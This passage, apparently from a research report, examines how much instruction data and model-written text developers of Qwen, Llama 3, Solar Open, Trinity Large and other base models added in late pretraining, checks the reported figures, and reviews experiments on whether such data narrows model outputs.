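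How the team filtered the synthetic text may matter more for output diversity than the missing word. They ran it through a general reward model and a specialised one for mathematics. A reward model scores responses, and developers usually train it on judgements about which of two responses is better. Late pretraining has no direct counterpart to preference training, but filtering with a reward model comes fairly close. The base model still learns by imitation, but it imitates text that a reward model scored highly. If the reward model gives high scores to only a narrow range of styles, the filtered text will be limited to that range. This mechanism is an inference, and the report does not measure it.

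The team also used Qwen2-Instruct chat models to score the rest of the data for quality and sort it by topic. They then reduced the share of e-commerce, social media and entertainment and raised the share of science and technology. Some of the text they cut was repetitive or machine-generated, so this step may have removed some unintended synthetic text, even though other steps added synthetic text on purpose.

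Data also moved from pretraining to post-training. To teach Qwen2.5's chat model to write long responses, the team took long texts from the pretraining corpora, generated queries to fit them, and used the texts as answers in SFT.

### Qwen3 and its "trillions" of tokens

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is more explicit. The team used Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder to write trillions of tokens in formats including textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code snippets. They also extracted text from PDF documents with a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, and refined it with Qwen2.5, which added trillions more tokens. Whether the PDF text counts as synthetic depends on how much the refinement changed it, which the team doesn't describe.

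Qwen3 went through three pretraining stages:

1. A general stage of over 30 trillion tokens.
2. A reasoning stage of about 5 trillion tokens, with a higher proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, and a faster decay of the learning rate.
3. A long-context stage of hundreds of billions of tokens.

The team gives no proportions for synthetic data in any of them. A rough lower bound is possible with some assumptions. "Trillions" has to mean at least two trillion. Suppose the team trained on all of that text once, and leave aside the long-context stage. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the synthetic shares of the first two stages, then

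$$30\,p_1 + 5\,p_2 \ge 2$$

The share rose in the second stage, so $p_2 > p_1$, and therefore

$$35\,p_2 > 2, \qquad p_2 > 5.7\%$$

Unless the team threw away a large part of what its models wrote, that comes to at least 286 billion synthetic tokens in the reasoning stage, about five times the synthetic text in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. The true figure could be much higher.

None of this separates instructions from textbooks and code. But even a small share of instructions would be significant at this scale, since one per cent of two trillion tokens is 20 billion, more than the 14.4 billion tokens of instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training. Qwen3's grade is "stated without amounts", and the amount may well be large.

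The Qwen3 team describes raising the proportion of synthetic data in the second stage, so the first stage almost certainly contained some already. A Stage-1 checkpoint, if anyone could get one, would have seen less synthetic data than the released base model, but still some. By contrast, Olmo 3's developers held instruction data and traces back for the later stages.

Together, the reports describe a chain of models producing training text for later models. Qwen2's chat models wrote text for Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 models wrote text for Qwen3, and Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages for Olmo 3. The Qwen3 team doesn't specify whether it used base or chat versions of Qwen2.5. Even the base versions would link Qwen3 to an assistant, because they had trained on text from Qwen2's chat models.

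### Llama 3: a short anneal on unnamed sources

Researchers have often treated Meta's Llama 3 as a more traditional base model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) offers some support for this view, but less than it might appear to.

Meta pretrained the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Roughly half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent non-English text. Training ended with an annealing stage, in which Meta lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and upsampled sources of "very high quality". Meta doesn't name those sources in its description of the stage. In a separate passage on annealing data, it mentions high-quality code and mathematics. It doesn't mention instruction data in either passage or in the rest of the section on pretraining data.

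In the passage on annealing data, Meta states that it left out the training sets of commonly used benchmarks, so that benchmark results would show how well the model learns from a few examples in the prompt. This excludes one source of instruction-like text, including the parts of collections such as FLAN that come from those training sets, but the annealing data could still contain chat data or synthetic questions. The statement covers only the annealing data.

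In Meta's experiments, annealing an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the GSM8K and MATH training sets improved its results on the corresponding validation sets by 24.0 and 6.4 per cent. The gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta says it did not anneal the released models on these training sets, but a hurried reader could easily take the 8-billion-parameter result as describing one of them.

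The stated length of the final anneal is odd. Meta puts it at 40 million tokens, with a context length of 128,000 tokens. Its table of training configurations gives a batch of 16 million tokens at about that length, so the whole anneal would have taken two and a half steps:

$$\frac{40\ \text{million}}{16\ \text{million}} = 2.5$$

That leaves very few steps for a linear decay, especially since Meta also averaged checkpoints taken during the anneal. Either the batch was much smaller at this point or the figure is a misprint. Forty billion tokens would give 2,500 steps, which looks far more normal.

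The difference matters because it affects how much instruction data the model could have seen in the anneal. If the anneal had 40 million tokens, then even if all of them were instruction data, they would amount to only about 1/360 of Olmo 3's 14.4 billion tokens of instruction data and traces. An anneal of 40 billion tokens could have included much more. In either case, a low learning rate might have limited the data's effect. Meta's main schedule for this model lowered the learning rate along a cosine to one hundredth of its peak, and if the anneal started near that rate, its data would have changed the weights relatively little.

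Chat models had some influence on Llama 3's earlier data. Meta had the chat version of Llama 2 judge whether web documents met a set of quality requirements, then trained a classifier on those judgements. The data also ran to the end of 2023, by which time people had been posting ChatGPT's output online for a year.

### What two surveys make of Llama 3

Secondary sources can change a grade by accident. Mo and colleagues write in their survey of mid-training that Llama 3 amplified reliable instruction-following data to improve reasoning over long contexts. Meta's account of its long-context and annealing stages contains no such statement. The survey's text also conflicts with its summary table, which leaves the column for instruction and question-answer data blank for Llama 3. The token counts for the anneal also differ, with 40 million in the text and 40 billion in the table.

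The same table marks Llama 3 as including "reasoning" data. That is accurate in Meta's sense of the word, which covers web pages containing mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, or code mixed with prose. In Olmo 3's table, "reasoning" data means traces written by a model. Someone comparing the two recipes by category name would wrongly conclude that both contained the same kind of text.

A different slip appears in the other survey. Tu and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an example of a mid-training mix with 30 per cent new datasets and 70 per cent ordinary pretraining data. Meta used that split in a test. To find out whether a small dataset was worth including, it took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and brought its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with the new dataset at a weight of 30 per cent. The proportions say nothing about the final anneal of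 the released models. (The 40 billion tokens in this test may be where the number in the other survey's table came from.)

Llama 3's grade for instruction data should therefore stay at "not mentioned", with a separate grade of "denied" for benchmark training sets. Llama 3 probably had less deliberate exposure than Qwen3, because annealing was a small part of its training, but we can't conclude from the documents that it had none.

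### Solar Open: amounts that don't add up

The Korean company Upstage publishes more numbers than most developers. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a 102-billion-parameter model pretrained on 19.7 trillion tokens. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, largely because the web has too little good Korean text. That would be 23 per cent of the pretraining total if all of it were used once. The synthetic share rose during pretraining from 10 per cent to 32, then 36, then 64 per cent, before a final specialised phase for which Upstage gives no share.

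Mid-training came next and mainly used difficult queries, each followed by two to five different solutions written by Upstage's Solar Pro 2 and several open models. Upstage formatted these as continuous documents rather than chats, so Solar Open, like Olmo 3, trained on requests and answers without turn markers in this stage.

The published amounts contradict each other. Upstage gives the total as 1,150 billion tokens:

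| Category | Tokens (billions) | Published share | Share of 1,150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 850 | 64% | 74% |
| Long context | 135 | 16% | 12% |
| Reused pretraining data | 170 | 20% | 15% |

The published shares for the last two rows fit a total of 850 billion tokens almost exactly, since 135 billion is 15.9 per cent of 850 billion and 170 billion is 20 per cent. If 850 billion is the size of the whole mid-training mix, reasoning data accounts for the remaining 545 billion, or 64 per cent. Alternatively, the published token counts could be right and the percentages wrong.

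Upstage puts the queries with several solutions at about half of the reasoning category. That gives

$$0.5 \times 850 = 425 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.5 \times 545 \approx 272$$

billion tokens. The absolute amount is therefore uncertain by more than 150 billion tokens, but the share of mid-training hardly moves, at 37 per cent under the first reading and 32 per cent under the second. It is safe enough to write that about a third of Solar Open's mid-training data consisted of queries with model-written solutions. Even the lower amount is about 19 times the instruction data and traces in Olmo 3's mid-training.

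Another published figure fails a similar check. Upstage puts synthetic data at about 80 per cent of mid-training and at about half of the reasoning category. If every token of the other two categories were synthetic, the total would still reach only

$$\frac{425 + 135 + 170}{1150} = 63\%$$

or 68 per cent under the smaller total. One of the two statements must be wrong, or Upstage used "synthetic" in two senses, perhaps counting only newly generated solutions in one place and all model-written text in the other.

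These documents gave Solar Open several approaches to the same query, from more than one teacher, whereas ordinary instruction data gives one answer per question. This might preserve variety in how the model solves problems. It might equally teach the model to list several approaches within a single response, while repeated samples remain much alike. Upstage's stated aim was to give reinforcement learning varied reasoning steps to recombine.

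### Trinity Large: generated and trained on are different numbers

DatologyAI curated the pretraining data for the American company Arcee AI's Trinity models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of those are rewritten web pages, another trillion are in languages other than English, and 800 billion are code. The methods for rewriting web pages included turning them into question-answer pairs, making their tone more instructional and packing the information more densely.

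The developers trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. They don't state how much of the synthetic text entered that mix. If every generated token went in once, synthetic text would make up about 41 per cent of the mix, and the model would have trained on roughly 7 trillion synthetic tokens. The true amount could be far lower if they used only part of what DatologyAI generated. They also don't give the share of question-answer pairs within the rewritten pages. By this report's definition those pairs are instruction data, so the grade is "stated without amounts".

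The timing is also unclear. The run had three phases, in a ratio of 13 to 4 to 3, with more mathematics and code in the later ones. Sirovatka and colleagues call this gradual shift mid-training, so it has no single starting point. They also say that every phase drew on the same sources in different proportions, which suggests that synthetic text was present from the start. If so, a checkpoint from the end of the first phase would have seen a smaller share of mathematics and code, but still plenty of model-written prose.

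The phrase "instruction-following, reasoning-trace, and code data" appears in this document's description of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Arcee supplemented a sample of pretraining text with this material when it built the vocabulary, which affects which strings get their own token. The phrase isn't evidence that the language model trained on the same examples, and the word "supplemented" suggests that the material came from outside the pretraining corpus.

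### Nemotron-4 and other second-hand disclosures

Nvidia, whose Nemotron data was a source of question-answer pairs for Olmo 3, used similar material in its own base models. According to the survey by Mo and colleagues, Nemotron-4 had 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining followed by 1 trillion of mid-training. Most of the mid-training text was text the model had already seen, weighted towards better sources. A smaller part introduced question-answer examples in the style of alignment data and gave more weight to subjects where the model was weak. Mo and colleagues don't say how large that part was.

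Two other entries in the survey openly describe the last stage of pretraining as preparation for instruction tuning. Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, began adapting to instruction tuning in a fast-decay stage that made up 12.5 per cent of its tokens. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had an annealing phase of 0.4 trillion tokens, of which 20 per cent, or 80 billion, were instruction-style data. If the survey's figures are right, that is about 13 times the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix.

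The errors about Llama 3 are not the only reason for caution. For IBM's Granite 3.0, Mo and colleagues list a first-stage mixture with 10 per cent instruction data, which would be a trillion tokens in a stage of 10 trillion, far more than any other amount here. But the eight percentages listed add up to only 60 per cent, so at least some must be wrong or missing. Granite should stay ungraded until someone checks IBM's own report. The entries for Nemotron-4, Yi-Lightning and Pangu Pro MoE have no such visible fault, but a study that depended on one of them should also check the developer's document.

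### The grades applied

The grades in the last column are for instruction data in the broad sense, including question-answer pairs, except in the row on benchmark training sets.

| Model | Stage | What is stated | Amount | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training | Tülu 3 SFT data and FLAN | 6.1 billion tokens | Stated with amounts |
| Qwen | Pretraining, no stage given | High-quality instruction data | None given | Stated without amounts |
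| Qwen2 | Pretraining, no stage given | Multi-task instruction data | None given | Stated without amounts |
| Qwen2.5 | Pretraining, no stage given | Synthetic text from chat models, filtered with reward models | None given | Implied |
| Qwen3 | Pretraining, with more synthetic data in the second stage | Model-written text, including question-answering and instructions | "Trillions" of synthetic tokens generated; none given for instructions | Stated without amounts |
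| Llama 3 | Annealing | Upsampled sources of "very high quality" | Whole stage 40 million tokens, possibly a misprint | Not mentioned |
| Llama 3, benchmark training sets | Annealing | Left out of the annealing data | Zero | Denied |
| Solar Open | Mid-training | Queries with two to five model-written solutions | About 272 or 425 billion tokens, depending on the reading | Stated with amounts, inconsistently |
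| Trinity Large | Pretraining, no phase given | Web pages rewritten in several ways, including as question-answer pairs | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated; none given for pairs | Stated without amounts |
| Nemotron-4 | Last trillion tokens | Question-answer examples in the style of alignment data | None given | Stated without amounts (second-hand) |
| Yi-Lightning | Fast decay | Early adaptation to instruction tuning | None given | Stated without amounts (second-hand) |
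| Pangu Pro MoE | Annealing | Instruction-style data | 20% of 0.4 trillion tokens | Stated with amounts (second-hand) |

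## What late instruction data changes in a model

Developers add instruction data and reasoning traces to late pretraining mainly to make post-training work better, and scores on base benchmarks often rise too. The gains can be large for the number of tokens involved. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the instruction data, because a late stage usually changes several kinds of data at once while the learning rate falls. The experiments below provide only indirect evidence on whether the same data also makes a model's answers more alike.

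### Testing a dataset before using it

To choose data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran short trials called microanneals. In each, they continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both runs are the same length, so extra training can't explain a difference in their scores.

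A candidate dataset makes up half of the tokens in a microanneal but a much smaller share of a real mix. The Tülu 3 data, for example, ended up as 1.1 per cent of the final mid-training mix. A dataset that helps at 50 per cent might do very little at 1 per cent. A model might also learn the same thing from two datasets, so adding both would be no better than adding one.

The team therefore also tested whole mixes. In the full comparison on 100 billion tokens, including the instruction data and reasoning traces raised the average base score by 1.9 points, from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score by 5.6 points, from 43.1 to 48.7. The other subjects therefore gained much less on average, and some may have declined.

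This is the most direct evidence that instruction data and traces improve a base model when used in realistic amounts. But the test doesn't separate the two, and several of the trace datasets are mathematical, so the traces may account for most of the gain. A mix of fixed length that leaves both out must also include more of other data, and the result depends partly on what that data is.

### How abruptly a base model can change

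OLMo-2-1B, a small model in the OLMo 2 family, trained on about 4 trillion tokens before mid-training and still performed near chance on several simple tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, followed it through eight checkpoints from general pretraining and two mid-training anneals of about 51 billion tokens each. Its accuracy jumped during the anneals:

| Task | Before the anneals | After |
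|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 37% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 27% | 60% |
| CopyColors (multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt) | 38% | 98% |

CopyColors requires no outside knowledge, since the answer is in the prompt, so the jump to 98 per cent probably means that the model learned how multiple-choice questions work. ARC-Easy uses the same format, so the model may have already known some of the science and only learned how to give its answer. It may well have learned the format from the FLAN questions in the mid-training data.

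The model's internal workings changed too. One task was to identify who receives something in a sentence. During general pretraining, disabling the components that mattered most for this task removed an extra 50 to 70 per cent of the model's accuracy compared with disabling random ones. After the anneals, the difference was 9 to 13 per cent.

Li and Subramani think the data mix probably caused the jump in accuracy. However, the learning rate fell during the same 51 billion tokens, and no run tested the two changes separately. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) measured how the same model's representations of different words related to one another at mid-training checkpoints. These relations varied while the learning rate was high and settled as it approached zero. That fits the idea that the falling learning rate contributed to the jump, although the data had changed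 in these runs as well.

### Effects on later fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues ran the more controlled experiment. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly from C4, a collection of ordinary web text. At a set point in each run, they began mixing in one kind of specialised data, while a control run continued on C4 alone. They then fine-tuned every model and measured its loss on held-out examples of the new task and on held-out web text, where a rise in loss indicates forgetting.

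The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. The token amounts follow from the reported starting points and shares. Negative numbers mean a lower loss than the control.

| Added data | Tokens added (billions) | Fine-tuning data | Change in task loss | Change in web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | about 23 | Python code | −0.286 | −0.005 |
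| Mathematics | about 10 | GSM8K | −0.091 | −0.116 |
| General knowledge and dialogue | about 9 | LIMA, a set of general requests and answers | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| FLAN instructions | about 2 | LIMA | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Code and mathematics data helped when the later fine-tuning was on the same subject. The mathematics mix also reduced forgetting, even though the model trained on it had less web text in its training than the control. Mismatched data could increase forgetting. For example, adding code before fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the web-text loss by 0.024.

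The instruction data made almost no difference. FLAN was added in the smallest amount, which might explain its result, but the mix of general knowledge and dialogue was nearly as large as the mathematics mix and did no better. That mix came from MiniCPM's late training data. MiniCPM's benchmark gains may come more from the other improved text in its decay phase, or from the larger size of its models. It seems wise not to credit gains to instruction data just because a training recipe includes it.

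Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a bridge between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They support this with a bound on forgetting. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text, $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning task and $\theta_0$ the weights before fine-tuning. After $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, under standard smoothness assumptions, the increase in pretraining loss is at most

$$-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k)\rangle \;+\; L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{*}\big)$$

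where $L_P$ measures how sharply $J_P$ can curve and $J_T^{*}$ is the lowest possible task loss. The first term is large when the two kinds of data pull the weights in opposite directions. The second is large when the model starts far from good performance on the task. A model that has already seen similar data starts closer, which lowers the second term. The formula only limits how much forgetting can occur, so it explains why mid-training could help without proving that it does.

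They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare models' internal representations before and after fine-tuning on code. CKA measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar and which are different, and a value of 1 means an identical pattern. Models that had trained on the code mix changed less in their final layer during fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned models ended up much alike whether or not they had gone through mid-training. If instruction data behaves as code did here, some of the change from base model to chat model has already happened in the base checkpoint. The instruction results above show little sign of this, but they measure loss after fine-tuning, when differences between the base checkpoints may have disappeared.

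### Effects on later reinforcement learning

Developers also use mid-training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained seven released base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion more tokens each. The data combined web text with mathematics, code, science and some chat conversations. They included the conversations because earlier work had found that a little instruction data makes reinforcement learning more stable. The conversations kept plain-text speaker labels, unlike those in Olmo 3.

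They then trained most of the models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The scores below are averages over mathematics, code and science benchmarks, for the best combination of data tried on each model.

| Model | Released base | After mid-training | After mid-training and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
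| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

Mid-training produced the larger gain in every case. Reinforcement learning did much worse without it. Granite's final scores were about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 points lower in code, and Llama and Mistral stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Nvidia's Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME without the extra mid-training, perhaps because its original pretraining already included stronger mathematical data.

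These gains are measured against each model before the extra training, so they include the effect of 27 billion additional tokens as well as the choice of data. Comparing mixes of equal length better isolates the effect of the data. In such a comparison, adding science to Granite's mathematics and code mix raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 19.0 to 29.1. No such comparison isolates the effect of the chat conversations.

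Some of the gain depends on how the test is run. In the main evaluation, mid-training raised Nemotron-H's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 49.5 to 76.6 per cent. In a separate test on 200 of those problems, using a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the original base model scored 66.6 per cent and the mid-trained one 61.6. A low base score can therefore mean that the model needed a different prompt.

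The weights changed far more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Granite's weights changed by 17.5 per cent in mid-training and then by only 0.03 per cent in reinforcement learning, measured as the length of the change relative to the length of the old weight vector. Reinforcement learning sometimes had a larger effect on behaviour, raising Llama's pass rate on the 200 problems from 43.1 to 64.6 per cent. But in a pipeline like this, a comparison that starts from the mid-trained checkpoint leaves out most of the change in the weights.

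Undisclosed mid-training data can also distort studies of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if the data contained the test questions, training with spurious rewards may appear to work as well as training with correct ones. They released Olmo 3's data partly so that researchers could check for this.

### Pretraining on nothing but instructions

In a more extreme experiment, *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models entirely on instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, matched the templates to web documents and had a model fill them in. At least 80 per cent of each answer had to be copied from the document. A judge model then filtered out poor pairs.

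In two comparisons, a model trained on instruction data scored higher on MixEval, a collection of mostly factual questions, than a model trained on the same amount of ordinary text from the same source. With 23 billion tokens, the instruction-trained model's accuracy was 31.7 per cent, against 17.8 per cent for the other model. With 300 billion tokens, the figures were 33.0 and 24.0 per cent. On everyday requests, a judge model preferred the instruction-trained model's answers in 73.6 per cent of comparisons with the smaller dataset and 63.6 per cent with the larger one.

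The test format probably accounts for some of this. Every benchmark used an instruction format for its questions, which the instruction-trained models, unlike the ordinary ones, had seen throughout training. Patel and colleagues concede that ordinary pretraining would probably be better for predicting ordinary documents.

They also trained a model on synthetic question-answer data from Nemotron, the source of some of Olmo 3's question-answer pairs. It scored 27.1 per cent on MixEval, compared with 24.0 for a model trained on ordinary text. On a test of open-ended requests, it scored slightly lower, at 3.4 out of 10 compared with 3.5. Question-answer pairs may therefore improve exam performance without making a model much better at answering like an assistant.

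Because people wrote most of the answer text, this experiment comes close to separating the effect of the instruction format from the effect of a teacher model's prose. The format alone seems to strongly affect length, since the resulting models consistently gave long answers and assigned low probability to short ones. They thus lost some variety in the form of their answers, even though their training data came from a huge range of human documents.

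### Why late data might narrow outputs

The argument starts from the training loss. For a given prompt $x$, let $p$ be the distribution of responses in the training data and $q$ the model's distribution. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y\mid x)\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the responses are. The second term measures how far the model is from the data and is zero when the two match. Training therefore pushes the model towards the variety in its data. If one teacher wrote all the responses and usually gives similar answers to a prompt like $x$, the model learns to do the same.

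Adding a few more teachers doesn't help much. With $K$ teachers, each supplying a share $w_k$ of the responses,

$$H(p) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k H(p_k) + \log K$$

For four teachers, $\log K$ is about 1.4, so mixing them adds at most as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. If the teachers resemble one another, it adds less. The limit is much higher for a forum with thousands of contributors.

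The overall share of instruction data can also understate its influence on the prompts that researchers care about. Suppose that text shaped like a request is $r$ times as common in the instruction data and traces as in the rest of the training text. If $\pi$ is their overall share, then their share among request-shaped prompts is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + 1 - \pi}$$

If $r = 50$, an invented figure, instruction data and traces would supply 89 per cent of the responses to such prompts at their 14.4 per cent share of Olmo 3's mid-training, but only 14 per cent at their 0.32 per cent share of all base training for the 7-billion-parameter model. It therefore matters that this data comes last. The teachers dominate the model's answers to requests if its behaviour mostly reflects the recent mix, but not if it reflects the whole of training. The learning rate affects which is closer to the truth.

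### Why it might not

Most of the late mix is still text other than instruction data, and training on it makes the model less likely to lose variety across all kinds of writing. A model can learn to answer questions in a teacher model's style and still produce varied continuations of a story or a news report.

Many synthetic datasets also vary their sources. They start from different human documents, so the teacher has something new to write about each time. In the larger *FineInstructions* dataset, Patel and colleagues counted 4.3 million different templates among 1.08 billion instructions, and no template accounted for more than 0.09 per cent. These figures measure the variety of the training requests, which doesn't guarantee varied answers to any one request.

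The loss function also does not reward a model for becoming narrower than its teachers. If a teacher gives a certain answer once in a hundred times and the model assigns it a probability of one in a million, each appearance of that answer in training adds 13.8 to the loss, compared with 4.6 if the model had matched the teacher. Rare answers therefore keep some probability. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward one successful answer repeatedly and does not inherently preserve the others.

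The kind of variety that disappears also matters. Given a request, a model trained only on web pages might answer it, add three more questions or continue with a forum signature. If late data teaches the model to answer, its outputs become more alike, but the number of different ideas among the outputs that answer the request may stay the same or grow.

Late instruction data seems likely to somewhat narrow the range of a model's responses, especially their style and length, when prompts look like requests. The case for a general loss of variety is weaker. Whether the range of ideas also narrows would depend heavily on how repetitive the teacher models are, which can't be determined from a list of the training data.

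### What the measurements can settle

Benchmark gains, lower losses and smaller changes in representation do not measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so a better model will repeat that answer more often, as it should. The same model might still write a hundred different short stories.

Runwal and colleagues report something closer to narrowing. They sampled eight responses to each of the 200 mathematics problems and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it produced. The table converts their average negative log-probability into a typical probability per token. The last column multiplies the average negative log-probability by the median response length to give a rough indication of uncertainty over a whole response.

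| Model | Stage | Typical probability per token | Median length (tokens) | Rough uncertainty per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | Released base | 68% | 120 | 46 |
| | After mid-training | 87% | 2,254 | 311 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Released base | 47% | 158 | 120 |
| | After mid-training | 69% | 1,052 | 397 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Released base | 85% | 452 | 75 |
| | After mid-training | 86% | 1,928 | 289 |

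The models became much more confident about each token in two cases and barely more confident in the third. Runwal and colleagues caution that this measures confidence, not predictive entropy. Their sampling settings also favoured likely tokens, which makes the responses look more predictable than they would if sampled from the model's full distribution.

The rough estimate of uncertainty over a whole response rose because the responses became much longer. This increase doesn't show that the responses contained a wider range of ideas. Two long solutions can follow the same method despite differing in hundreds of words, and changing one word in a short answer can reverse its meaning. Token probabilities can't distinguish differences in wording from differences in meaning. Doing so would require sampling repeated answers to the same open-ended prompts before and after mid-training and comparing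 their meanings.

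## Testing a checkpoint whose recipe is unknown

When a developer's documents don't establish what a base checkpoint was trained on, researchers can test how it behaves. The five tests below are ordered from least to most resource-intensive, and the first needs only a few hundred sampled responses. None of them can prove the presence or absence of instruction data, because models also learn from ordinary web pages how to answer questions, and a model trained on plenty of instruction data may still fail a test if the format is unfamiliar.

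### A bare question

The simplest test is to give the model a question with no surrounding text and record separately whether the continuation starts with an answer and whether the model then ends the document. Some late data could teach a model to stop as well as to answer. Olmo 3's flashcards, for example, are very short documents.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the first half of this test on six base models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave each model 500 questions from the MATH training set and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response answered the question or only continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without such a prompt, and Liu, Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that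 it was "a nearly pure base model".

A checkpoint's ability to answer mathematics questions is weak evidence of instruction data, since textbooks and forums also put solutions after problems. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at different kinds of factual question during training. The model became competent at open questions at 85,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions at 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice only at 868,000. It became competent at verifying statements in the long-context stage. It could therefore answer open questions long before its late training.

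Everyday requests make a better test. A web page containing the sentence "Write a two-line note asking my neighbour to move his car" rarely continues with the note. A model that writes the note and stops has probably trained on requests paired with responses. The result doesn't show when in training this happened, or whether people or a teacher model wrote the responses.

A model that fails the test may only need a different cue. The chat data that Runwal and colleagues used had plain-text speaker labels, and a model trained on such data might answer only after a label. DeepSeek-V3-Base's low rate shows that it had not learned to answer bare mathematics questions, which is a narrower finding than that the model is "nearly pure". The test is worth repeating with a blank line after the question, with the words "Question" and "Answer", and with speaker labels. Describing a helpful assistant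 in the prompt would make the result unreliable, because a base model may then imitate one whatever its late pretraining data contained.

Scores on instruction-following benchmarks also need a reference point. IFEval, for example, checks whether responses obey explicit instructions. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports IFEval scores of 36.4 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 80.5 for the chat version. A base model can therefore score well above zero even when its developer mentions no instruction data.

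### The chat template

The next step is to put the same questions into the chat template of the corresponding chat model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got gibberish, so they had to switch to plain prompts that began "Answer the following question". They concluded that the chat format comes from post-training, not the base weights. They mention the failure in a methodological note and don't count how often it happened.

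The Qwen3 team, however, states that pretraining included instructions. Both can be true, because instruction data can be stored as plain text, without the special tokens that a chat template uses to mark turns. A model learns how to use a token from text that contains it. If a developer leaves the turn markers out of the instruction data, as the Olmo 3 team did, a template puts several unfamiliar tokens into the prompt at once, and the output can become incoherent. Plain-text storage would explain the Qwen3 result, but this is an inference.

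An even simpler cause of failure is that the turn-marker embeddings are zero. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron base model that had no instruction-following interface yet but could still answer mathematics questions. A remark that a smaller model's turn-marker embeddings "are not zero" implies that the larger model's were. Anyone with the weights can check this in a minute, which is worth doing before interpreting a failure.

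A strict output format can also hide what a base model can do. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight base models on BFCL, a benchmark in which models call software tools. A simple system prompt and more forgiving rules for reading the calls raised the average success rate from 5.6 to 15.6 per cent. The share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 15.2 to 49.1 per cent. On another tool-use benchmark, the same changes made almost no difference.

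Gibberish under a template is therefore very weak evidence about instruction data. A fluent answer is somewhat more informative, but the model might be ignoring the markers and responding to the words between them. If the model also ended its answer with the end-of-turn marker, that would be stronger evidence, since a model has few chances to learn this from ordinary web pages. Even this would show only that the model had trained on text in the chat format, not how much.

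Running every prompt with and without the template helps separate the effect of a model's weights from the effect of the prompt format. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this method.

### Accuracy and reinforcement learning without a template

If a base model scores higher on questions without a template than with one, it may have trained on questions and answers in plain text. Liu and colleagues drew this inference about Qwen2.5. They tested two Qwen2.5 mathematical base models on five benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. The table gives the average scores.

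| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template (a described conversation, with tags around reasoning and answer) | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Worked examples are the traditional way to get answers from a base model, but using the question alone improved on them by 60 to 70 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math had question-answer data from a chat model in its pretraining. They suggest that the developers joined each question $q$ to its answer $o$ and trained on the whole text, which would maximise

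$$\log p_\theta(q,o) = \log p_\theta(q) + \log p_\theta(o\mid q)$$

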